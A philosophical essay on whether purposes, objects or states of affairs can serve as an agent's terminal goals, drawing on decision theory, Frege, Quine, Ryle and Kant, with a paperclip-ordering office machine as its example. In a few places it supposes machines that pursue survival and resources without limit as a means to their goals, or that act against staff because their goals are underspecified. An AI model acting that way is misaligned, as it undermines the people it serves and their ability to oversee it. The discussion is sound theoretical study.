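# Whether purposes can serve as coherent terminal goals for an agent

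## What are goals, purposes, meanings and referents?

A terminal goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. People use the notion to explain and predict the behaviour of both people and machines. The definition leaves open what sort of thing a goal can be. Suppose an office manager tells a machine to keep the office supplied with paperclips. The machine's goal might be the clips themselves, a certain number of clips, or what the clips are for, which is mostly holding sheets of paper together.

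All three goals lead the machine to order a box of paperclips when the cupboard runs low, so an observer could not ordinarily tell which goal it has. The difference may show if the office stops using paper. If the goal is a number of clips, the machine keeps filling the cupboard. If the goal is what clips are for, it stops ordering because there are no sheets left to hold. If the goal is the clips themselves, it is unclear what the machine should do. It might guard them, polish them, or stop the staff from taking them, and philosophers disagree about whether a bare object is something an agent can want.

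The example raises the general question of whether a purpose can be a terminal goal, or whether a terminal goal must be a state of affairs. A state of affairs is a way things could be, and a clause beginning with "that" can express it ("that there are 500 clips in the cupboard"). Answering the question requires terms from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and from the philosophy of language.

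### Terminal and instrumental goals

People want most things because of what those things lead to, and goals of this kind are called instrumental. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of plastic, which people make because it is useful, not because they love making it.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls terminal goals "final goals". He doesn't define the term formally, but he consistently uses it for what an agent values for its own sake. He chooses odd examples because he argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. His imaginary machines count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely, or make as many paperclips as they can. None of them needs to place final value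 on its own survival, but each has an instrumental reason to survive, because surviving lets it keep pursuing its goal.

Someone can want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. The entry also describes someone who wants to be civil and so decides not to yell at a drunk in the street. Keeping quiet is an instance of being civil, rather than a means to it, and philosophers call the wish to keep quiet a "realizer" desire. Acting for a purpose sometimes looks more like this than like building a factory to get plastic.

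Decision theorists make the division between ends and means exact with a utility function, which is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number so that an agent can rank its options. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky works through a small case. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) he imagines someone whose sister has pneumonia. There are two outcomes, "sister lives" with a utility of 1 and "sister dies" with a utility of 0. There are two actions, giving penicillin and not giving it. The agent believes that the sister has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and a 0.3 chance without it. To score an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

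EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Here A is an action, O is a possible outcome, U is utility and EU is expected utility. Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and not giving it has an expected utility of 0.3, so the agent gives the drug.

Penicillin is not in the utility function. Its value comes entirely from the agent's probabilities, so if the agent came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, that value would collapse while the utilities stayed the same. The terminal goal is therefore part of the utility function, and the instrumental goals are part of the agent's beliefs. Yudkowsky insists that outcomes have utility and actions have expected utility, and that these are different types of quantity even though both are numbers, just as wind speed and temperature are.

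He also raises a problem for the plain-English definition. Suppose that saving the sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. Nobody would save her then, so her life seems valuable only on condition of its consequences, and therefore not terminal. The formal model avoids this problem by assigning a number to each outcome as a whole. In the outcome "sister lives and the Earth is gone", the sister's life can count for its own sake while the loss of the Earth counts for more.

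The model includes outcomes but not objects or purposes. Its inventors chose this setup rather than deriving it, so we cannot use the model alone to determine what an agent can want.

### What "purpose" can mean

Bostrom's abstract uses the phrase "final goals (purposes)". In this usage a purpose is a terminal goal, so purposes can be terminal goals by definition. The word has three other uses for which the question is not trivial, and the paperclip machine could encounter all of them.

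A purpose can be a function, meaning what a thing or role is for. A paperclip's function is to hold sheets together, even if the clip stays in a drawer and nobody ever uses it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers of mind hold that the purpose of a desire is to produce action, much as a bodily organ has a biological purpose, even if a given desire never moves anyone to act.

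A purpose can also be an intent, which is what the giver of an instruction wanted to achieve by it. Suppose the office manager gave her order because colleagues kept interrupting her to ask for clips. Her intent was to get some quiet, which is not the function of a paperclip. A machine could serve that function perfectly and still defeat her intent by ringing her twice a day to ask about sizes. Bostrom means intent when he writes of an artificial agent "serving some beneficial purpose as intended by its creators".

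Finally, a purpose can be a standing concern, something an agent keeps caring about with no point at which it is finished. The online essay *The Purpose of Purpose* gives compassion as an example, and contrasts the goal of living to 100, which a person either meets or misses, with caring about staying alive, which goes on for as long as the person does. (Philosophers also speak of "standing desires", meaning desires that are not at work in the mind at the moment. That is a different idea. A wish for new skates can lie dormant for weeks and still end at the shop.)

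A goal can be precise without having an end point. The essay compares purposes to feedback systems such as a thermostat, which repeatedly measures and corrects the temperature. A thermostat never finishes, but its target is a specific temperature set on the dial. Calculating pi is also precisely defined and has no last step. Conversely, an agent may never stop working on a goal that does have an end point. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose final goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a small chance that it miscounted, so if it has no reason to conserve resources, it may keep checking, and acquiring more resources to check with, indefinitely.

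### Sense, referent and the wish for a sloop

A goal has to be about something, and it can be about the same thing in more than one way. The thing that a word or representation stands for is its referent. In the 1890s, the German logician Gottlob Frege argued that there is more to meaning than the referent. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for the planet Venus. If meaning were only the referent, "the morning star is the evening star" would be as uninformative as "the morning star is the morning star", but people had to discover that it was true. Frege called the way an expression presents its referent its sense. The everyday word "meaning" covers both sense and referent, so it causes trouble in arguments about goals.

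The difference between meaning and referent matters when we describe what somebody wants. A person may want to photograph the evening star but have no wish to photograph the morning star, because they never learned that the two are the same planet. Replacing a name with another that has the same referent usually keeps a sentence true, but it can make a true report of a wish false.

A related distinction separates wanting whatever fits a description from wanting a particular thing that happens to fit it. The American philosopher W. V. Quine illustrated it with a sailing boat. "I want a sloop", Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, observed, has two readings. There may be a certain sloop that I want, perhaps the blue one at the end of the jetty. Or I may want "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. In logical notation, where ∃x means "there is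 an x", the two come out roughly as follows:

- Some particular sloop: ∃x (x is a sloop, and I wish that I have x)
- Any sloop at all: I wish that ∃x (x is a sloop, and I have x)

The two readings differ in whether "there is" stands outside the wish or inside it. Quine called the reading about one particular boat relational and the other notional. Philosophers now usually call them *de re*, "about the thing", and *de dicto*, "about what is said", though *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three ways of defining the pair. The rough distinction is enough for discussing goals. A machine with the *de dicto* goal of having clips in the cupboard would accept any box of clips. If it had a *de re* goal about the box that came on Monday, it would treat replacing that box as a loss.

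Quine went on to find a difficulty in the *de re* reading that brings Frege's problem back. Ralph has noticed a man in a brown hat behaving oddly and suspects him of spying. He has also seen a respectable man at the beach, whom he takes to be no spy. Ralph doesn't know that both are the same man, Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy seems to depend on how one describes Ortcutt, but a belief about the man himself was supposed to avoid that dependence. Quine's repair treats such a belief as a relation among three things (Ralph, Ortcutt and the attribute of being a spy), with the result that Ralph believes of one man both that he is a spy and that he is not. Quine held that wishing and striving work the same way. For example, a machine could protect "the oldest box" and throw out "the damaged box" without registering that they are the same box.

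### Category errors

The sharpest objection to naming a purpose as a goal is that doing so commits a category error, which is to apply to one kind of thing a notion that fits only another kind. A standard example is "Two is green". The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake" and gave its best-known illustration. In *Descartes' myth* (1949), Ryle imagines a foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything the visitor has already seen is organised, but the visitor mistakes it for another building.

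Another of Ryle's cases is closer to purposes. A newcomer to cricket learns what the bowlers, batsmen and fielders do, then asks which player supplies the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do their jobs, rather than a separate job. Ryle does not deny that the University and team spirit exist. The newcomers are wrong only about what sort of thing they are looking for. Likewise, someone who calls it a category error to have a purpose as a goal need not deny that purposes exist.

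It is less clear how much damage such a charge does, because philosophers have no agreed definition of a category mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* reviews several attempts and finds them too vague, too broad or dependent on a contested theory. For example, if a category mistake is ascribing a quality that only things of another category can truly have, then "two is odd" would be one, since only odd numbers are odd, but that sentence is merely false. Many philosophers and linguists hold that category mistakes are meaningless. Quine disagreed, and attributed that view to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". So the oddness of a sentence about goals proves little. Showing that a purpose cannot be a goal requires an independent account of what a goal must do and a demonstration that a purpose cannot do it.

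### Three tests of a coherent terminal goal

None of the writers above says what makes a terminal goal coherent. The three tests proposed below are new, though each draws on these writers' ideas.

A coherent terminal goal has a satisfaction condition, which is what must be the case for the goal to count as achieved, or as achieved to a given degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She might be satisfied by drinking a cup soon, by drinking one someday, or by merely possessing one, soon or someday. If there is a fact about which of these would satisfy her, her desire has a satisfaction condition, even if she has never put it into words. The test should not demand more precision than that, since nobody lists every proviso in advance, such as that the tea must not be stale or full of arsenic. The agent also doesn't have to be able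 to verify success. Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips has a precise condition but isn't certain that it has met it. The definition includes degrees of achievement to cover goals like calculating pi, where more digits are better and no number of them is enough.

The goal must also rank the agent's options. A goal that favours no available action over any other can't guide the agent's choices, however clear its content. The same entry mentions a desire that pi be a rational number, whose satisfaction condition is exact but impossible to meet. In Yudkowsky's scheme, every action would have the same expected utility, because none has any chance of making pi rational. The ranking need not start out as numbers, but the goal must supply comparisons between options. The entry cites a result from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work, which shows that one can work out how strong a minimally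 rational person's preferences are from a large enough set of pairwise preferences (A over B, C over D and so on).

Last, the goal keeps its content as the agent learns. A goal that changes every week could still make sense on each day, but if new facts about the world could replace it without any change of heart, then it depended on something else and was not terminal. Instrumental goals should change in this way. For example, an agent that wants to give penicillin only while it believes the drug cures will stop wanting to when it loses that belief.

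Some changes leave a goal's content intact. Bostrom distinguishes changing one's final goals from changing one's beliefs about them, which people often do as they come to know themselves better. He also notes that an agent may need to rewrite the representation of its goal when it changes its ontology, the stock of objects and states in which it describes the world. Suppose the paperclip machine first treats "paperclip" as a basic item in its description of the office, and later describes everything as arrangements of atoms. The word "paperclip" has no place in the new description until something settles which arrangements count as paperclips. The goal keeps its content if the machine, using the new description, classifies old cases as it did before, and classifies new ones, such as a plastic clip or a bent one, in a way that follows from what the goal was about before.

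## Is it a category error to name a thing or a purpose as a goal?

Oddness alone does not show that a paperclip or a purpose is the wrong kind of thing to be a goal, so anyone who alleges a category error needs an argument. One argument concerns things. Call it the achievement argument:

1. A goal is something that an agent can achieve.
2. Nobody can achieve a thing. (An agent can make a paperclip or buy one, but it can't achieve one.)
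3. So no thing is a goal.

Another argument concerns purposes. Call it the finality argument:

1. A purpose is what something is for.
2. A terminal goal is for nothing further.
3. So no purpose is a terminal goal.

The achievement argument is valid, so if it fails, one of its premises is false. The first premise is plausible only if achieving a goal to some degree counts, since nobody can finish calculating pi. The second premise holds on that reading too, because an agent can't achieve a paperclip even to some degree. The remaining question is whether everything an agent wants for its own sake is something it could achieve. Philosophers writing about desire have debated a closely related question.

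### Wanting chocolate and wanting to eat it

We can say that Jenny desires chocolate, or that Jenny desires that she eat chocolate. Propositionalists think the second form is the better guide to what a desire's content is. They hold that every desire is a desire that something be so, and that its content is therefore a proposition, which is what a "that" clause expresses and which can be true or false. Objectualists hold that the content of some desires is just an object or a property, such as chocolate. *Advantages of Propositionalism* (Sinhababu 2015) defends propositionalism without committing to a theory of what propositions are. On this view, the conditions that satisfy a desire need only be the same as those that make the proposition true, which is very close to the first premise of the achievement argument.

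Sinhababu imagines that Jenny wants to make love to the actor Johnny Depp, and that Charles, a cannibal, wants to eat him. Both "desire Johnny Depp". If Depp himself were the whole content of each desire, Jenny and Charles would want the same thing, which is a bizarre description of the case. An objectualist might answer that they do want the same thing, but for different reasons. Sinhababu replies that their reasons are that Jenny wants to make love to Depp and Charles wants to eat him. This brings back the propositional desires that the objectualist was trying to avoid.

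He also argues that objects by themselves explain very little behaviour. Jenny, for example, wants chocolate and a diamond necklace. Given the chance, she eats the chocolate and wears the necklace, rather than the reverse. Someone who knew only which objects she wants could not predict this.

Thagard (2006), in *Desires Are Not Propositional Attitudes*, defends the objectual view partly by appealing to animal desires. As Sinhababu reports the argument, most mammals can't represent themselves, which is why they fail mirror tests, and they can't represent abstract relations such as causation. A propositional desire for food would require an animal to represent both itself and its relation to the food. So animals simply desire food, and since human hunger is probably much like animal hunger, people usually do too.

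Sinhababu answers with the example of a dog named Rover, who wants some meat and wants Lassie. Rover tries to eat the meat and mate with Lassie, never the reverse. Sinhababu thinks that whatever in Rover accounts for this difference helps make his desire for the meat a desire that he eat it, even if he has no abstract understanding of eating.

The disagreement is about what it takes for a desire to have a content. Thagard has to assume that a desire can involve a relation only if the animal can represent that relation. Sinhababu has to assume that people attribute desires to explain what a creature does, feels and notices, so a desire's content must include whatever those explanations depend on. Sinhababu's assumption suits terminal goals better, because people use the notion of a terminal goal to explain and predict behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire makes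 a related point about an owl that wants a vole. There seems to be a fact about which outcome would satisfy the owl, most likely that it eats a vole soon. Even if Thagard is right about what an owl can represent, the owl's desire would still have a satisfaction condition.

Objectualists can also move the relation from the content to the attitude, so that Jenny has a desire-to-eat directed at chocolate and a desire-to-wear directed at a necklace. Sinhababu objects that this enormously multiplies the kinds of desire and leaves psychologists unable to explain why wanting to eat something and wanting to wear something are so alike. This is a good objection for human psychology, but it has less force against a machine that only ever does one thing with objects. A shopping list can consist entirely of nouns because the shopper already knows to buy what is on it. Similarly, "paperclips" could be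 a complete entry in the settings of a machine whose only job is to buy whatever the settings name. That machine would still have a satisfaction condition, but part of it would be in the settings and part in the rest of the program.

Sinhababu admits that he has no formula for turning nouns into clauses. He says only that to desire x is to desire that some state of affairs involving x obtain, and that one has to know something about the person to say which. He also leaves open whether love can be analyzed as a set of propositional attitudes. Lovers have many propositional desires, such as that the beloved be happy, and he suspects that love may be a rich collection of such attitudes. Kant's idea that persons are ends raises a similar doubt about whether every end is something to bring about.

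### Nobody wants a proposition

Replacing objects with propositions risks another category error. On most accounts a proposition is an abstract object, and an agent can no more achieve a proposition than it can achieve a paperclip. Merricks (2009) argues on related grounds in *Propositional Attitudes?* that desires are never attitudes to propositions. He wants his children to flourish, but he does not want the proposition that they flourish, and he thinks it would be pathological to want an abstract object in the way that he wants his children to do well.

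Merricks considers three ways of repairing the idea, working mostly with the example of a man who fears that a tiger will attack him. Applied to his children, they go like this:

- Perhaps wanting them to flourish consists in having a desire that is fulfilled just in case the proposition is true. Merricks agrees that the two always go together, but he thinks this gets the explanation backwards. He has that relation to the proposition partly because he wants his children to flourish, so the relation can't be what the wanting consists in.
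- Perhaps it consists in wanting the proposition to have the property of being true. But that is also a desire that something be so, and the same analysis applies to it. He would have to want it to be true that the proposition is true, and so on without end.
- Perhaps it consists in wanting the world to be as the proposition represents it. Either the same regress begins, or one stops it by explaining that this just means wanting the children to flourish, and then the analysis has gone in a circle.

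He thinks belief differs from desire, because a desire can go unfulfilled but can't be false. A belief can be true or false, so it needs an object that can be true or false, such as a proposition.

The argument depends on distinguishing a proposition from what makes it true. The proposition that the children flourish is true because they flourish, not the other way round. Merricks therefore has to reject theories on which a true proposition is an event or a fact. He does so partly because one of them, an early theory of Bertrand Russell's, implies that there are no false propositions. His argument also has to cover every credible analysis of desire as a relation to a proposition, and he acknowledges that someone might produce a new one.

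This gives objectualists less help than it seems to. Merricks accepts that a "that" clause can fully express the content of a desire. (Other philosophers have persuaded him that no series of clauses can fully express some desires, such as desiring a person, but his own argument doesn't depend on this.) Sinhababu notes that Merricks is attacking a stronger view than Sinhababu's own, and the two can both be right about most desires. When a father wants his children to flourish, for example, a clause expresses what he wants, but he wants neither the clause nor the proposition. Lycan, in *In What Sense is Desire a Propositional Attitude?*, also reaches a compromise. He agrees with the doubters that the content of a desire works differently from the content of a belief, but he doesn't think this makes desire non-propositional.

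The achievement argument should therefore contrast objects with states of affairs. An agent whose goal was literally a proposition would be no better off than one whose goal was literally a paperclip, and it might mistake a sentence about clips for the clips themselves.

### Clauses leave things out too

A defender of nouns could point out that "that" clauses are often incomplete as well. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, describe Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator is spoiled, and she leaves it there. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

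1. If drinking any milk at all would satisfy Millie's desire, then she is disposed to do whatever she believes will result in her drinking milk.
2. She believes that drinking the spoiled milk would have that result, and she is not disposed to drink it.
3. So it is not the case that drinking any milk at all would satisfy her desire.

They insist that Millie still told the truth when she said she wanted to drink milk. They compare her with a man who lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, and tells people at a party in London that he lives in Paris. He could have been more exact, but he has nothing to take back. A woman who lives just outside the city limits and says the same thing would have to correct herself if pressed. Millie is like the man, because wanting fresh milk doesn't stop her from wanting milk.

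So a report that uses a clause can still leave out part of the satisfaction condition. Millie's condition is more specific than her sentence, and the evidence for it is what she is disposed to do. Grant and Phillips-Brown point out that their argument works equally well if desires are not attitudes to propositions, so it doesn't favour either side of that dispute. But it bears on the achievement argument. If a true report of a goal can omit part of the condition, then a report that uses only a noun can also be true. "Jenny desires chocolate" is true, and her behaviour shows what she wants to do with it. The achievement argument is a reason to deny that the chocolate is the whole goal, but not a reason to avoid such reports.

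Some desires are also conditional. The Stanford entry gives the example of wanting a beer later if one is not too tired. It is not obvious what satisfies this desire when one is too tired. Shaw (2020) argues in *Desire and Satisfaction* that there are several concepts of satisfaction, and that separating them removes one difficulty that conditional desires pose for the standard propositional view.

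### What "paperclips" leaves open

Suppose someone types the single word "paperclips" into the office machine as its terminal goal, and nothing else in the machine supplies a verb. All of these conditions fit the word:

- At least one paperclip exists.
- As many paperclips as possible exist at midnight on 31 December.
- The machine itself makes paperclips, and the more it makes the better.
- Nobody ever loses or destroys a paperclip that is now in the office.
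- Anyone in the office who wants to clip sheets of paper together can do so.
- There are 500 paperclips in the cupboard.

A machine that wants at least one paperclip to exist has almost nothing to do, since there are plenty already. If a supplier offers to deliver a million free paperclips, a machine that wants as many as possible should accept, but one that wants to make paperclips itself gains nothing from the delivery.

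Some of the conditions require opposite acts. Suppose the cupboard contains 100 clips weighing 1 gram each, and the machine can melt them down to make clips weighing 0.4 grams each. If utility is the number of clips that exist at midnight on 31 December, ignoring clips elsewhere, melting gives a utility of 250 and leaving the clips alone gives 100, so the machine should melt them. If utility is instead minus the number of present clips that anyone loses or destroys, melting gives −100 and leaving them alone gives 0, so the machine should leave them alone. The same thing happens if a member of staff asks for a clip to hold together a report that she is about to post to Australia. A machine whose goal is for people to be able to clip paper hands one over, while a machine whose goal is to keep every clip refuses.

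The word "paperclips" gives no reason to prefer either act, so it fails both the test that a goal must rank an agent's options and the test that it must have a satisfaction condition. Even with an exact definition of a paperclip, the conditions would still conflict. Specifying one particular clip wouldn't help either, because the machine could preserve it, use it, copy it or send it elsewhere. Sinhababu says it is unclear what desiring an object would be apart from any way of interacting with it. He notes that even wanting to exist in the same world as the object is wanting a state of affairs.

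### Goals in formal theories

Researchers who build formal models of goals have mostly avoided the dispute by deciding in advance what type of thing a goal is. Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, use first-order logic to set out the inferences that ordinary people make about their own goals and other people's. They write

(goal e a)

for "e is a goal of agent a". Here e is an eventuality, which is their word for a state or an event. Normally it is a type of eventuality that many particular states or events could satisfy. If the goal is that there be clips in the cupboard, next month's supply will do as well as this month's.

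The choice of type makes it possible to connect goals to actions. If an agent wants e2 and believes that e1 causes e2, then, other things being equal, the agent comes to want e1 as a subgoal. Someone who wants the light on, and believes that flipping the switch turns it on, wants to flip the switch. Hobbs and Gordon then define trying to achieve a goal as carrying out a subgoal because it is a subgoal. The agent succeeds if the trying causes the goal to occur, and fails if it tries and the goal doesn't occur. If the agent tries and the goal occurs for some other reason, the agent has neither succeeded nor failed. An example is a student who studies for the final exam, scores zero, and passes anyway because the professor gives everyone an A as a political protest.

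On these definitions, a goal must be something that can occur and that other events can cause. A paperclip doesn't fit this description well. In Hobbs and Gordon's notation, things can "really exist" just as events can, so someone could substitute a clip for e and count its existence as success, but that would implicitly choose the first condition on the paperclip list.

In the theory, things can still be important to an agent. A thing's importance depends on how its properties and the events it takes part in affect the agent's goals. A box of clips can be important to the office machine because part of the machine's goal is for the box to be in the cupboard. This account is a formal counterpart to Sinhababu's view that desiring x is desiring some state of affairs that involves x.

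Planning programs work in a similar way. In STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, a goal is a condition on the state of the world, such as that the clips are in the cupboard. The program searches for a sequence of actions, each with prerequisites and effects, that makes the condition true. It also uses the condition to determine when to stop searching, which it couldn't do with only the name of an object.

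None of this refutes an objectualist, because Hobbs and Gordon stipulate rather than argue that goals are eventualities. But an objectualist who wanted a working theory would need another way to connect actions to goals and to tell success from failure.

A goal of the right type can still be unusable. Hobbs and Gordon assume that every agent has a single top-level goal, "thriving", and that all its other goals arise from its beliefs about what will make it thrive. They deliberately leave thriving undefined because cultures and individuals differ so much over what it involves. For most people it includes staying alive, but for a soldier or a rescuer it may not. Thriving is an eventuality, so having it as a goal is not a category error. But a machine with no beliefs about what thriving consists of could not use it to choose between actions.

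The achievement argument therefore shows that a bare thing can't be the whole content of a terminal goal, but it doesn't show that people misspeak when they name a thing as their goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on category mistakes points out that whether a sentence is odd in this way can depend on context. "That is green" is fine when said of a pen, but odd when said of the number two. "My goal is paperclips" likewise makes sense to a listener who can supply the missing verb.

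### Purposes that serve nothing further

Functions are not bare things. Holding sheets of paper together is something that happens, so the achievement argument doesn't touch it, and an opponent of purposes has to rely on the finality argument. That argument has acceptable premises, but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. To call something a purpose is to say that something else is for it. To call a goal terminal is to say that it is not for anything else. Writing F(x, y) for "x is for y", the two claims about a purpose p are:

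- p is a purpose: there is an x such that F(x, p)
- p is terminal: there is no y such that F(p, y)

The purpose of one thing can also be an agent's terminal goal. Paperclips can be for holding paper together, and some agent can want paper held together without any further purpose.

The argument becomes valid if one adds the premise that whatever something is for must itself be for something further. But that premise rules out all terminal goals, whether they are states of affairs or purposes, and every chain of purposes would have to go on forever or loop back on itself.

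*Consciousness as a Distributed Ponzi Scheme*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that purpose, meaning, agency and belief have circular definitions and justifications, and that this is acceptable. It compares them to money, which is worth having because other people expect it to be worth having. A commenter disagreed, writing that a chain of instrumental goals ends in a terminal goal, and that it is a category error to call a terminal goal "unjustified" or "useless" because only instrumental goals have to promote higher ones.

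The post's author asked how this differed from saying that a terminal goal requires no justification. The commenter replied that to "require" something is to need it for the sake of some terminal goal, so the phrase sounds strange when applied to terminal goals themselves. It is like defining a king as the rank that doesn't follow the king's orders. That definition is technically accurate, but the commenter thought it more sensible to say that following the king's orders concerns subjects, and that applying the idea to a king is a category error.

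The comparison with a king doesn't show a category error. If a king doesn't follow the king's orders, then it is true to say so, however odd it sounds, and it is also true that a terminal goal has no justification from a higher goal. Calling a terminal goal "useless" isn't a category error either. Some terminal goals are useful, as when a father wants his child to do well for the child's own sake and also sleeps better when the child does, so the claim that another terminal goal is useless could be true. But being useless is no defect in a terminal goal, and this counts in favour of purposes. Someone who says that holding paper together can't be a terminal goal, because it has to be for something, is asking for a justification that no terminal goal needs.

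Hobbs and Gordon's account of artefacts helps explain why the finality argument is tempting. They define functions in terms of goals. Roughly, a change that an object goes through is a function of the object if some possible agent would have that change as a goal. The function of a part is whatever it contributes to the function of the whole. A car's function is to move people from place to place, and the steering wheel contributes to this by making the car go in particular directions. The definition doesn't require the function of the whole car to serve anything else, but anyone who thinks mainly about parts will conclude that a function always serves something further.

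On this account, a function is an eventuality, so it is the right type of thing to be a goal. Even the function of a part can be a terminal goal. An agent could want, for its own sake, that a certain car go wherever the driver points it, and not care whether anybody gets anywhere. This would be a strange thing to want, but no stranger than wanting to count the grains of sand on Boracay. Although steering is a means to transport in the car's design, it is not a means to anything else in the agent's hierarchy of goals.

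A desire can also have a function that is not part of what the agent desires. Even if the father's wish for his child to do well has the biological function of producing action, it doesn't follow that producing action is part of what he wants.

The finality argument therefore fails for intents and standing concerns as well as for functions. Somebody else could want the office manager's quiet for its own sake, and a compassionate person need not be compassionate as a means to anything. However, naming a function may still not be enough to specify a goal. Taken literally, Hobbs and Gordon's definition makes rusting a function of cars, since some possible agent could want cars to rust. Even when everyone agrees on the function, its name can leave a lot unspecified. "Holding sheets of paper together" contains the verb that "paperclips" lacked, but it doesn't specify which sheets, or how many.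 One machine might make sure that anyone who wants to join two sheets can do it. Another might clip together every sheet in the building and then print more. Both machines would be serving the function of a paperclip, but the staff wouldn't want the second one.

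## Can an agent act for the sake of something it is not trying to bring about?

The achievement argument rests on the premise that a goal is something an agent can achieve. Immanuel Kant thought this was false of some ends. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he distinguished an end to be effected, which an agent acts to produce, from a self-existent end, which already exists when the agent acts. A finished bridge is an end to be effected for the people building it. Kant's self-existent ends are persons, whom he thought we must never use merely as means.

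If persons can be ends in this sense, a terminal goal doesn't have to be a state of affairs. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found the idea perplexing, because "end" ordinarily means something to be brought about.

### Ends that already exist

Kant wanted there to be ends that an agent can act for without trying to bring them about, because he was looking for a will that is good unconditionally. Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, reconstructs his reasoning. The value of a result always depends on conditions, so a will that acts only for results can't be unconditionally good. Something other than an expected result must be able to move the will. Kant's first candidate is the idea of law itself, but on Velleman's reading he soon replaces it with a person's rational nature, meaning the capacity to care about things reflectively and to act for reasons, which is different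 from cleverness. Every person already has this capacity, so someone can take it as an end without wanting to bring it into existence.

Kant says that we should conceive of such an end only negatively, as one "against which we should never act". For example, respect for a colleague might stop someone from lying to get her vote without giving them anything to bring about.

Paul Guyer and Thomas Hill, by contrast, read Kant as saying that respect for rational nature also requires promoting people's freedom or helping them pursue their own ends. Velleman objects that this would turn rational nature into one more thing to produce, like happiness. He admits that one passage, in which Kant writes of promoting humanity as an end, seems to support his opponents. He suggests that Kant is talking there about promoting nature's purpose for humanity, and that people must develop their talents because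 neglecting them would be acting against their humanity. This reading is rather strained, but the philosophical question doesn't depend on it, because there could be ends that nobody is trying to produce even if Kant also wanted people to promote something.

### Going to church for your mother's sake

Velleman's argument for such ends starts from ordinary language. It uses "aim" for a result that someone acts in order to achieve, and goes roughly as follows:

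1. An end is that for the sake of which someone acts.
2. A man can go to church for the sake of his dead mother.
3. He does not go in order to achieve his mother.
4. So his mother is an end of his action but not an aim of it.

The obvious reply is that "for his mother's sake" is short for something like "in order to fulfil his mother's wishes". Fulfilling her wishes is a state of affairs, so her son would have an ordinary aim after all.

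Velleman answers by imagining that a stranger once gave the mother his seat on a bus. The stranger saw that she wanted to sit down and acted to fulfil that wish. But he had no feelings about her in particular, and may just have been in the habit of deferring to elderly ladies. He acted for the sake of fulfilling her wish, not for her sake. Her son also wants to fulfil a wish of hers, but for her sake. The proposed paraphrase leaves out this motive, which the stranger lacked.

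A propositionalist could try a longer paraphrase, in which the son wants to do something that mattered to his mother in particular. Velleman answers that mentioning her makes a difference to the son's motives because his desire for the outcome comes from an attitude he already has towards her. This is a version of the objectualist's move of putting the relation into the attitude. Sinhababu's complaint that the move multiplies kinds of desire has less force here, because Velleman needs only a few attitudes, such as respect and love.

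Someone might say that an attitude to a person can move us to act only through a desire for some outcome. Velleman is willing to grant that nobody can act for his mother's sake unless he wants some outcome for her sake. He denies only that the mother, as an end, reduces to that outcome. So even on his view, an agent that acts for a person's sake may always be trying to bring about some outcome for that person's sake.

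### Whether love has an aim

Velleman thinks love works in a similar way to respect. On his account, love is an awareness of a person's value that disarms our emotional defences against that person. It often leads to kindness because it leaves us open to the other person's needs, but it has no aim of its own. Many philosophers have instead analysed love as a set of desires, usually to be with the beloved and to do her good. Velleman says a lover who consisted of urges to share, please and impress would be "an interfering, ingratiating nightmare". He also objects that people dearly love cranky grandfathers and meddlesome aunts whose company they can't stand, and that the thought of a close friend can fill someone with love without any urge to do something for the friend.

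Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, argue that love does aim at the beloved's good. They draw on two Danish thinkers, Søren Kierkegaard and K. E. Løgstrup, who both start from people's dependence on each other. Løgstrup thought that whenever we deal with another person, we hold something of that person's life in our hands, even if it is only a passing mood. If so, someone who pays loving attention to another person will notice that person's needs as well as their worth, and those needs call for care.

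They take the worry about interference seriously and give two answers. First, people agree about many basic needs, so someone who finds a stranger having a heart attack shouldn't agonise over whether medical help is in the stranger's interests. Second, Løgstrup distinguishes a person's well-being, which may be in our hands, from her will, which isn't. Caring for her never includes taking over her own responsibilities. Kierkegaard describes what love achieves as helping someone "to stand alone", and a lover with that aim would have a reason to stop interfering. Foster (2016), in *The Priority of the Good Over Right in Love*, adds that close friends learn from experience when help is welcome, and that care isn't inherently meddlesome just because it sometimes goes wrong.

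These replies are convincing against the example of the nightmare lover, which shows only that some aims are bad ones for love to have. They do less damage to Velleman's wider claim. He too expects a loving person to help in an emergency, so the disagreement is about whether the care is part of the love or an effect of it. And even if love does aim at a person's good, wanting her to do well for her sake still differs from wanting it for some other reason.

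In *Of Soulmates and Old Spouses* (2026), Lord uses that difference to develop an intermediate view. He agrees with Velleman that love requires an appreciative awareness of the beloved's value, and that caring is common but not essential. But he thinks someone's love can consist of caring at a given time, if the caring came from such an awareness. He compares this to his belief that his kitchen table is black, which is still a perceptual belief when he isn't looking at the table because he got it by looking. A man who looks after his wealthy uncle because he expects to profit may do everything a loving nephew would, but his caring isn't love because it didn't come from an appreciative awareness of his uncle's value.

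### Persons first, outcomes second

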